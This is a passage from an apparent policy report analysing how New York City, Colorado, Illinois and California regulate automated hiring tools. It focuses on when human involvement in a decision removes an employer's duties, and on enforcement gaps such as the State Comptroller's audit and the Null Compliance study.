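Talogy's example has a formula, but where recruiters have no fixed rule for using a score, as in *Better Together*, nobody can look up the score's weight, and the recruiters themselves may not know it. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers can use identical models and have different legal duties because they describe their internal processes differently.

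### How the definition narrowed

The council's statute does not define "substantially assist". The department supplied the three alternatives in its first draft of the rules, in September 2022. The third alternative in that draft covered a tool used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a civil liberties group, objected that even this draft was narrower than the statute. Industry groups wanted the definition narrower still. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2022) asked the department to delete the third alternative and exclude tools that do not result in a final employment decision. It argued that a hiring manager may still choose whom to interview after software has reviewed every candidate.

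BSA, the software industry's trade association, whose members include Workday, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP, asked for the smaller change of deleting the words "or modify". In its *Comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection’s Proposed Rules* (2022), BSA argued that "substantially" implies a relatively high threshold that an output does not meet by merely contributing to or modifying a conclusion.

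In December 2022 the department published a second draft without those two words. It said public comments had led to its changes, but didn't identify whose comments had led to this one. The deletion matches BSA's request exactly, though that alone doesn't prove BSA's letter caused it.

Suppose a recruiter rates an applicant eight out of ten, then sees a low score from the tool and lowers the rating to six, too low for an interview. Under the first draft, the employer would have needed an audit because the score had modified a human conclusion. Under the second, the employer could argue that the recruiter had changed their own mind and that the score hadn't overruled anything.

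The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) called the deletion "a loophole that could swallow the law". The center warned that employers could describe outputs as recommendations, which people would rubber-stamp or hesitate to contradict. It wanted the department either to keep the ordinary meaning of the statute's words or to cover any output that was "an important or significant factor" in the decision.

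The group slightly overstated the danger from rubber-stamping. A recruiter who approves every recommendation without considering anything else is relying solely on the output, so the first alternative still applies, although this may be hard to prove. The group's point about hesitation is stronger. A recruiter who reads each CV but rarely dares to disagree with the tool has considered other factors, and the employer can say it gave the tool no more weight than the CV.

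BSA also had a reasonable point, because "modify" could have covered trivial changes, such as when a score led a recruiter to raise a rating from eight to nine and seven was enough for an interview. The department could have covered only modifications that changed whether an applicant advanced. Instead it deleted the word, which also excluded cases where a score led a recruiter to lower a rating from eight to six, below the interview cutoff.

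Reactions to the second draft followed commercial interests fairly closely. In its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023), the software vendor Workday praised the definition and asked the department to keep it. SHRM (2023), an association of human resources managers, thought it was still too broad and wanted the department to exclude scheduling tools, skill-screening technologies and personality assessments.

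The final rule of April 2023 kept the second draft's three alternatives unchanged, so neither SHRM nor the Center for Democracy & Technology got the change it wanted. The department broadened its description of the technologies covered. It also rejected the idea that the law should cover only final decisions, and added to its CV-screening example that the employer needs an audit even if it uses the tool only early in the process.

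The second draft had also defined screening to cover only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion, and the final rule kept this limit. Employers therefore need no audit to use software that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply. People the software never suggests have no right to a notice either.

### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* tested what an applicant could find out about employers' use of these tools. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and contacted employers in case the students had missed anything.

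The students found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. The searches were often frustrating because employers put the documents in website footers, drop-down menus or lists of other legal notices. Some supposed notices merely assured applicants that the company did not rely solely on such tools, which does not by itself exempt a tool from the law.

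These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law by failing to publish an audit. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations. An employer might:

- not use such a tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
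- still be looking for an auditor;
- have kept the audit results private;
- have sent its notices by email or post; or
- have published the documents where the students did not find them.

Some of these would be breaches, but others would be lawful. An outsider can't tell which without knowing what software the employer uses and how much weight the employer gives its output. A notice may be missing from the employer's website because it was emailed instead, but that can't explain a missing audit summary, which must be available on the website.

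Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 claimed that the law did not apply to them. Their answers are consistent with a narrow definition that excludes most employers, but they don't show which employers had no hiring tool and which had decided that their tool fell below the threshold. Another employer said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The law changed that employer's behaviour, even though there was no audit for anyone to read.

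The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. They also searched less than five months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been arranging their first audit.

The published audits are probably not typical either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with poor results may reasonably fear a discrimination claim more than a fine of $1,500 a day, especially if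 nobody is likely to discover that it uses the tool.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. When the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies, they found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA. One company may account for several instances, so this does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

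The word "potential" also matters, because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty establishing whether an employer's tool met the definition. Even so, the difference between one and 17 is too large to dismiss as a disagreement over borderline cases. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the audit judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews.

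*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the department received only two complaints in two years. The auditors also tested whether complaints reached the department by making 12 calls to 311, the city's public helpline. Staff directed only three correctly.

Better call handling would help, but applicants would still have little to report. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants usually know these things only if the employer has disclosed them, and employers that disclose their tools are less likely to be breaking the law. In its own checks, the department also had particular trouble finding violations at employers that did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

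Enforcement that relies on complaints is therefore badly suited to this law. *Null Compliance* adds that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively or to compel employers to hand over evidence. The department could examine websites, as it did for the 32 companies, but a website does not show how a recruiter used a score.

### The city's response

DCI Consulting reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it expects more structured enforcement. DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 that the criticism could lead to a stricter approach. Both firms advise employers on compliance, and their forecasts are not evidence that the city has begun to fine more employers.

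Local Law 144 was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) cited the audit as one of three developments employers should follow. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The report may strengthen the case for reform, but requiring it does not extend Local Law 144 to any more tools.

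More inspections could catch the employer in the 1,000-applicant example, whose records would show that the recruiter never opened the 650 lower-ranked files. Inspections would do much less about an employer whose recruiters open every file with the score on the screen and say the score counts no more than experience. To reach that employer, the city needs a broader scope test, such as the "important or significant factor" test that the Center for Democracy & Technology proposed or the one Colorado has adopted. The council may not need to pass a new law, because the narrow definition comes from the department's own rules. The department could amend them, as it did between its first and second drafts.

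## When does Colorado law apply if a person makes the final decision?

Under New York City's rules, an employer can avoid a bias audit by giving a hiring tool no more weight than its other criteria. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* has a lower threshold. From 1 January 2027, it will apply to any tool whose output plays more than a trivial part in a decision and affects the result, even if a person makes that decision. But under the state's rules, an employer can avoid the law by proving that the person decided independently.

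### The 2024 Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first law on this subject, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024, but it never took effect. The law covered AI systems that made important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, or were a "substantial factor" in such decisions.

The Act defined "substantial factor" much more broadly than ordinary English would suggest, where "substantial" implies a large influence. Mondaq's *Understanding The Colorado AI Act* explains that an AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This included any prediction or recommendation that someone used as a basis for the decision.

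Suppose a recruiter dislikes an applicant's CV, sees that the tool also gave it a low score, and rejects the applicant. The low score may not have affected the decision, but a very high score might have made the recruiter reconsider. The employer would therefore have struggled to argue that the score could not alter the outcome.

Employers could still dispute what counted as "a basis" for a decision. If scores appeared on every recruiter's screen, an employer could claim that its recruiters ignored them. The Act also exempted tools for narrow procedural tasks. Tools that detected patterns in past decisions were exempt too, if they were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without sufficient human review". The EU's AI Act has very similar exemptions, and neither statute defines how much review is enough.

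Rejected applicants could have appealed under the 2024 Act, and the appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". Few employers could have refused to review a CV on that ground, because a person can almost always read one. Employers would have had a better excuse if they had used a behavioural game that measured reaction times, since a recruiter can't judge milliseconds by eye. The greater weakness was that the Act didn't define "human review", so an employer could have simply asked someone to look at the score and confirm it.

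### Repeal before the Act took effect

The 2024 Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. A bill passed in 2025 moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to Braidwood (2026), who runs the AI compliance company GLACIS.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" by name. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026. The federal government intervened in the case. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to a stay of enforcement on 27 April, according to Tech Jack Solutions, and Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May.

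xAI's lawsuit was probably not the only cause of the repeal. Colorado had already postponed the Act before xAI sued, and Tech Jack Solutions also lists corporate lobbying and the governor's working groups as causes.

### What "materially influence" means

Under the new law, a tool "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a "de minimis" factor (one too small to matter) and affects the outcome. The law gives constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying as examples of how an output can do this. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

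A tool can meet both conditions even if people's opinions carry far more weight. Suppose a tool's score makes up 20 per cent of an applicant's total, a recruiter's and a manager's ratings make up 40 per cent each, and the pass mark is 60. An applicant who gets 65 from each person and 20 from the tool scores 56 overall and fails. New York City's law probably wouldn't apply, because each human rating counts for twice as much as the tool's score. Colorado's law should apply, because this applicant would have passed on the human ratings alone.

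An employer that uses a covered tool must tell applicants beforehand and keep records for at least three years. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can then request "meaningful human review" and ask how to correct inaccurate data. People outside Colorado who apply for jobs there have the same rights.

The law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing". In its summary, the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner writes "or" instead of "of", and the legislature probably meant "or". Read literally, the exclusion would not cover software that summarises CVs for a recruiter who is choosing whom to interview. A second exclusion covers such software if it produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially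 influences the decision.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed defining "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. Under that definition, software could summarise a CV as "eight years in sales, two as team leader" and keep the exemption, but "limited leadership experience" would be an inference.

This distinction works poorly when a summary omits something important. If the software leaves out the two years as team leader and the recruiter reads only the summary, the applicant may not get an interview because of a tool that made no assessment of them. The state could argue that the software did more than summarise, but the state would first have to discover the omission.

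### Whether the new law is narrower

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) calls the new framework "decidedly narrower", and Zweifel-Keegan also describes it as narrower than its predecessor. But Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects it to cover most tools that evaluate people, since an employer would have little reason to buy one whose output barely mattered.

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Davis Polk mainly discusses what employers must do, while Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner discusses which tools the law covers.

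| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Software that uses personal data to help decide about people, with exclusions |
| Influence required | Output assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Small businesses | Some exemptions | No exemption |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care, risk programme and impact assessments | No equivalent duties |
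| Human review on request | If technically feasible; no definition | To the extent commercially reasonable; detailed definition |

The 2026 law's duties are clearly lighter. It covers a wider range of technology, and National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) adds that small businesses have lost their exemption. But its influence test is narrower, because an output must now affect the outcome, whereas before it only had to be capable of doing so. If the recruiter who disliked the CV would have rejected the applicant whatever the score, the law does not apply.

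Nobody can rerun a hiring decision without the tool's score. The recruiter may not know whether the score made a difference, and the applicant has no way to know. The number of tools the law covers therefore depends largely on who has to prove that the score influenced the decision. The legislature left that question to the attorney general to settle through rules.

### Two proposals in August

On 11 August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two possible standards for material influence. Under both, the state would presume material influence if a tool ranked, scored, classified or recommended a person, the decision-maker saw the tool's output or received only information the tool had screened, and the decision was consistent with the output. The standards differed in how an employer could rebut this presumption.

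Under the first standard, a factor was de minimis only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. A factor was not de minimis merely because others mattered more. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the recruiter had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the score, had never viewed the score, or had made a decision contrary to it.

Under the second, a factor was de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor". The employer could show that the recruiter had the authority and knowledge to decide, and had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the decision. The repealed Act also used the phrase "substantial factor", but its 2024 definition covered almost any output that could matter, while this proposal excluded outputs that mattered less than other evidence.

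The first standard was closer to the statute, because "de minimis" ordinarily means trivial. It also dealt better with automation bias. A recruiter who sees a score of 30 before opening a CV may look for faults in the CV and then believe that the CV alone decided the outcome. If the recruiter records a judgement before seeing the score, the score cannot have influenced that judgement.

The second standard was easier for employers to follow. Many employers buy a ranking tool so that recruiters can begin with the strongest candidates, which they can't do if the ranking stays hidden until they have assessed everyone. Under the second standard, an employer could show recruiters the score and still rely on their careful review. But the employer would have to rule out that the score had shaped the review, and the proposed standard didn't require any evidence of that.

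### The October draft and the businesses' objections

The department received more than 60 comments by early September, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), and published a revised draft on 6 October. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes the revised draft's examples, in which the presumption applied if a tool scored candidates for promotion, even though the manager also interviewed everyone and read their files. It also applied if a tool ordered applicants from "strongest" to "weakest" without giving them numbers. An employer that hired from a shortlist produced by a staffing company's tool also remained responsible.

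At a hearing on 26 October, participants disagreed about cases where the tool and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some wanted the test to depend on whether people actually relied on the tool, while others supported the presumption.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that several provisions of the draft rules went beyond the statute and asked the department to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

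Agreement between a tool and a recruiter is weak evidence that the tool influenced the recruiter, because a good tool and a good recruiter will both reject someone who plainly can't do the job. But the employer holds the records that could show how the recruiter decided, so it is reasonable to make the employer produce them. It is also hard to argue that a presumption exceeds the statute, because the legislature expressly allowed the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this point.

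The Chamber's complaint about timing was stronger. It asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules were published, and for an analysis of their cost. According to Crenshaw, the department replied in the letter accompanying its draft that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while businesses adapted. Crenshaw objected that this promise was undefined and didn't bind future enforcement. Weiser's second and final term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to keep the promise.

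### The rules adopted in November

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main passages. The state presumes that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

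In August the decision also had to be consistent with the output before the presumption arose. In Staney's account of the adopted rules, a mismatch instead appears among the evidence that an employer can use to rebut the presumption. An employer can also show that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
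- had the authority to conduct their own review; and
- had enough expertise in the subject.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no such evidence.

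The department therefore kept the presumption that the Chamber wanted to narrow, but let employers rebut it in much the same way as under the more lenient August standard. It also required that the reviewer have enough time, which neither August standard did. This helps against nominal review, because a recruiter who rejects 200 people in ten minutes can't have had time to assess them properly, even if the recruiter has full authority and excellent judgement.

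The example may still exempt more decisions than the statute does. A manager can do a lot of independent work and still let the score settle a close choice between two candidates. The score would then affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor, which is all the statute requires. Evidence of the manager's interviews shows that other things influenced the decision, but it doesn't rule out the score's influence. If the attorney general accepted that evidence anyway, a careful human review would take the decision outside the law, much as it does under Article 22 of the GDPR.

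### The 1,000-applicant example in Colorado

The employer would find it easiest to rebut the presumption for the 40 people whose files the recruiter read and rejected. The presumption applies because the recruiter saw the ranking. But the recruiter also read each CV and rejected applicants whom the model had ranked near the top, and the employer can use both facts as evidence. Its rebuttal should succeed if its records show what the recruiter examined and for how long.

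The employer has no good argument that the law doesn't apply to the other 650 applicants, because nobody considered anything about them except their rank, and the ranking determined which files the recruiter saw. Barnes & Thornburg notes that the adopted rules also cover output that filters or narrows the information a decision-maker considers, and gives the similar example of a manager who mainly interviews the highest-ranked of several hundred applicants. It makes no difference whether the recruiter in the 1,000-applicant example stops reading after the 50th file or selects the remaining names and clicks "reject".

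If the recruiter spends a minute on each of the 700 files, with the scores on the screen, and departs from the model in 14 cases, the presumption covers every decision. The departures are direct evidence of independent review in those 14 cases, but the employer needs proof for the other 686. A minute may be enough to check three minimum requirements for a warehouse job, but it is plainly too short to compare candidates for a senior engineering post.

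This employer could improve its evidence by hiding each score until the recruiter has recorded a provisional view. This would add little work, since the recruiter already opens every file.

The more serious loophole is that each employer first decides for itself whether its evidence rebuts the presumption that the tool mattered. An employer that believes it does will not notify rejected applicants, explain the tool's role to them or offer them a review. The applicants will then have no reason to complain, and the state may never ask for the evidence. New York City's law has the same weakness, but employers in Colorado take a greater risk because a regulator who does ask can start from that presumption.

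### What the reviewer must do

If the law covers the decision, a rejected applicant can request meaningful human review. The employer chooses the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The statute adds four requirements. The reviewer must:

- consider relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training to conduct the review;
- not "default to the system output"; and
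- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the types of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output addresses review in name only more directly than the EU's AI Act, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The ban is still hard to enforce, because a reviewer may nearly always agree with the model without deferring to it.

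The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have made this easier to check. Reviewers would have had to give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence, not simply repeat the tool's general logic. Employers would have had to record who the reviewer was, what they could see and when they did the review.

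Under the same draft, whenever feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the employer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. According to National Law Review, the October draft allowed reviewers from inside or outside the company. Staney reports that the adopted rules prohibit AI from assisting in the review.

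One example in the August draft fit poorly with the statute. A shop uses a tool to refuse someone a credit card because their credit score is below its threshold. The reviewer checks that the tool worked correctly and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. That may be sensible for a fixed threshold. But a reviewer who treated a job applicant in 600th place the same way would check that the model had ranked the CV as designed, without reading the CV themselves. The statute requires the reviewer to consider available primary evidence, which here is surely the CV.

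### When a review is "commercially reasonable"

Employers must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act would have required it if "technically feasible", which gave employers little basis for refusing because of cost. The new phrase makes cost relevant, so applicants have a weaker right to a review, although the law now defines review better.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft listed seven factors for deciding whether a review is reasonable, including the harm to the person, the employer's size and capacity, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. The employer had to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumed a review to be reasonable only where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and its examples concerned housing. An applicant rejected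 for one job among many would probably not qualify.

If a company received 1,000 applications for a vacancy, left 650 unread, and only 65 of those applicants asked for a ten-minute review, it would find it hard to argue that the reviews were unreasonable. If all 650 asked, the reviews would take about 108 hours, and the company would have a better argument for shortening them or refusing some. The limit could therefore help employers most when they use software to reject the most people. The draft's reference to size and capacity partly offsets this, since those employers also tend to be the largest.

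A review may come too late. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review. An applicant who first hears about the tool 30 days after the rejection could get an answer 75 days after the rejection, even if they request a review immediately. The August draft would have suspended the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". For a single vacancy, that could mean leaving the job unfilled, and few employers would consider that possible.

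### Enforcement and the xAI case

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and applicants gain no new right to sue. National Law Review puts the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation. If each of the 650 missing notices counted as a separate violation, the employer in the example could theoretically face $13 million in fines, compared with the $547,500 a year that *Null Compliance* calculated for New York City.

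A fine of that size is unlikely for a first mistake. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, they must first notify the employer, which then has 60 days to fix it. This doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations. An employer that sent applicants no notices could often wait to send them until the attorney general objected, though someone else would probably have the job by then.

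The cure period ends on 1 January 2030. The same subsection requires the attorney general to report each year on enforcement actions and cures, so the reports that would show how the system had worked are due to end then too. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. With so few staff, the department will probably depend heavily on complaints.

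The attorney general must also issue an opinion on the rules before they go to the secretary of state, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). To be final by 1 January, they must be published by 12 December.

The xAI lawsuit could delay enforcement for longer. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to file a motion asking the court to block the new law and, if necessary, amend its complaint. Counting from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. Moore & Van Allen caution that xAI may not file the motion. If it does, the court's order bars enforcement until 14 days after a ruling, but employers' duties will still begin on 1 January unless the court blocks the law.

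## How do Illinois and California treat human involvement?

In Colorado, a hiring decision falls outside the state's law if the employer proves that a person made it independently. Illinois and California each have two sets of rules for hiring tools. In each state, human involvement can remove some or all of an employer's duties under one set but makes no difference under the other.

### Illinois: the video interview law

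The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act covers employers that use AI to analyse applicants' video interviews. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* summarises most of the Act's requirements. Before the interview, the employer must notify applicants, explain how the AI works and which characteristics it evaluates, and obtain their consent. The employer may share a video only as needed for the evaluation, and must delete it within 30 days of an applicant's request. All of these requirements apply even if a recruiter watches every video.

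One duty does depend on whether people are involved in the decision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Report of demographic data* (section 20 of the Act) applies to an employer that "relies solely upon" AI analysis of a video interview to choose whom to interview in person. The employer must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it invites, those it doesn't invite and those it hires. The state's commerce department must then tell the governor and legislature whether the data show racial bias.

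Suppose 700 people record interviews and the employer invites the 50 with the highest AI scores to a further interview. It invites 40 of the 400 white applicants (10 per cent) and 10 of the 300 Black applicants (3.3 per cent). If the AI alone made the selection, the employer must report these figures, and the state can see that white applicants were three times as likely to be invited.

Now suppose a recruiter glances at each applicant's CV for ten seconds, with the AI score on the screen, and then invites the same 50 people. This takes just under two hours. The employer can argue that it relied on the recruiter's impressions as well as the AI, so it has nothing to report, and the state never learns about the gap.

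The argument is weaker if the recruiter looks only at the scores, because the employer is still relying only on the AI, even if a person approves each decision. If the recruiter also glances at the CV, the employer can point to information other than the scores. Section 20 sets no minimum for how much that information must matter, and it has no equivalent of the EU regulators' requirement that a reviewer have actual influence on the result.

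On a literal reading, the employer can avoid section 20 without involving a person. If it averages the video score with another program's score for the CV, it no longer relies solely on the analysis of a video interview, although software still makes every decision. It could also hold the next interview by video call, since section 20 only covers selection for in-person interviews.

The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) states that the department received no data for the year ending 30 November 2024. This doesn't prove that employers evaded the law. Perhaps no employer in Illinois let AI alone choose whom to interview, or some employers may not have known about the duty to report. But without data, the department could not give the legislature the analysis of racial bias it had asked for each year.

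Limiting the duty to employers that rely "solely" on the software is a poor choice, because a biased score does the same harm when a recruiter follows it as when the software sends the invitations itself. There is still a reasonable case for some limit, because employers would otherwise have to collect sensitive information from many more applicants.

### Illinois: the Human Rights Act amendment

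The state's newer law, House Bill 3773, avoids this problem. Enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, it amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. According to the summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, an employer violates the Act if it uses AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring, promotion, dismissal or other employment decisions. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics such as race, and they must give notice when they use AI for these decisions.

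*Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* (Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026) quotes Illinois's definition of AI, which covers systems that generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The law therefore covers a tool that only makes recommendations, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The law firm Ogletree Deakins adds that the definition has no specific exemptions and that, with limited exceptions, the Act covers anyone who employs at least one person in Illinois for 20 or more weeks of the year.

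The duty to give notice probably covers job applicants, but the wording leaves some doubt. Employers must notify "an employee", and the Act's definition of that word expressly includes people who apply for apprenticeships but not people who apply for ordinary jobs. An employer could therefore argue that it owes applicants no notice. The argument is weak because the amendment expressly covers recruitment and hiring, and notifying only existing staff would leave out most of the people those decisions affect.

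Rules from the Illinois Department of Human Rights could settle the point. Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Draft AI Notice Regulations* (2025) describes a first draft that required notice whenever an employer used AI to influence or facilitate a covered decision. The Illinois State Association of Counties' *Navigating the Future of Fair Hiring* (2026) confirms that employers would have had to notify both applicants and current staff.

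The Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed rules on 15 May 2026 and invited comments until 29 June, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026). The rules would have required notices to explain how the employer was using the tool and what kinds of data the tool considered, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Within a month the department temporarily withdrew the proposal and cancelled the public hearing. Seyfarth stresses in *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) that the statute still binds employers, though it is unclear what a compliant notice looks like. Any new version will need approval from a legislative committee.

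Under this law, an employer whose model has ranked 700 applicants owes the same notice and faces the same liability for discrimination whether or not a recruiter selects the bottom 650 names and clicks "reject". Individuals can enforce the amendment through the Human Rights Act's existing procedures, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*.

But the applicant in 600th place has no right to ask a person to read their CV. If the model ranked them low because it misread an unusual CV layout, and the error was unrelated to race, sex or another protected characteristic, the amendment entitles them only to the notice.

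### California's privacy regulations

California's privacy regulations take the opposite approach. The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted them in July 2025, and they formally took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Employers have longer to comply with the rules on automated decisions. Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* gives a deadline of 1 January 2027, the earlier of the two reported.

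The regulations apply to businesses with annual revenue above $26.6 million and to those that process large volumes of personal data, according to the employment law firm Littler. Non-profit organisations and small employers are exempt. Hiring is one of the "significant decisions" that the regulations cover.

A tool falls under these rules only if it "replaces" or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The second phrase sounds as if it covers a tool that does most of the work while a person does the rest. It doesn't. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the definition, under which a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the tool's output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person's part to count as human involvement, that person must:

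- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

During the consultation, one critic complained that the definition was still too broad, and another wanted it to mention AI explicitly. The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected both criticisms in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments.

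The conditions rule out the crudest nominal reviews, such as rejecting 650 people with one click. A recruiter who doesn't know whether a score of 62 measures experience or similarity to current staff fails the first condition, even if they have full authority over the outcome.

The rules are harder to apply to the recruiter who spends a minute on each of the 700 files and departs from the model in 14 cases. The regulations set no minimum review time and, unlike Colorado's rules for reviews on request, don't forbid a reviewer to default to the output. If this recruiter understands the score and reads the CVs, the employer has a good argument that the rules don't cover the tool at all. Its lawyers may well recommend this route, since National Law Review tells businesses that with enough human involvement they can use such technology and avoid the "burdensome compliance activities".

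If the recruiter reads only the top 50 files, the model has decided on the other 650 applicants without human involvement. The employer must give notice before it uses the tool, when it can't yet know who will be in the top 50, so it would have to notify all 700, including those whose applications the recruiter later reads carefully.

### The opt-out and its exceptions

When the rules apply, people can generally opt out of having the tool make a significant decision about them, and they can ask how the business used the tool in their case. An applicant who opted out before the ranking would need to be assessed another way, most likely by a person. This could help the applicant more than a review after the rejection, because the job would still be open.

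Few applicants are likely to get this choice, because the regulations have two exceptions that matter in hiring. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes both.

The first exception lets an employer offer applicants an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must understand and analyse the tool's output, much as in the test for human involvement. They must also consider what the applicant submits in support of the appeal.

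Under the hiring exception, the employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. The exception applies only if the employer uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job and to decide whether to hire them, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A model that scores CVs for suitability would usually meet the purpose condition. A tool that predicts how little pay an applicant would accept probably wouldn't, because it doesn't assess ability.

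The employer is the first to judge whether its tool works and doesn't discriminate, although this is a question of fact. An employer that has never tested its model could assume that it qualifies, and an applicant would need evidence about hundreds of other applicants to prove otherwise.

California defines competent human review in detail but excuses most employers from providing it to applicants. This exception reduces the incentive to fake human involvement. Under the GDPR, an employer that admits its rejections are solely automated may be breaking a prohibition. In California, an employer that admits this and meets the hiring exception mainly has to send notices and answer requests for information, which could cost less than having a recruiter read 700 files.

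### California's civil rights regulations

An employer that avoids California's privacy regulations by adding a human reviewer is still subject to the state's civil rights regulations. These have applied since 1 October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making", as quoted in National Law Review. The Council, which wrote the regulations, had included tools that facilitate human decisions from the start, after a 2021 hearing on algorithmic discrimination (California Civil Rights Council, 2024).

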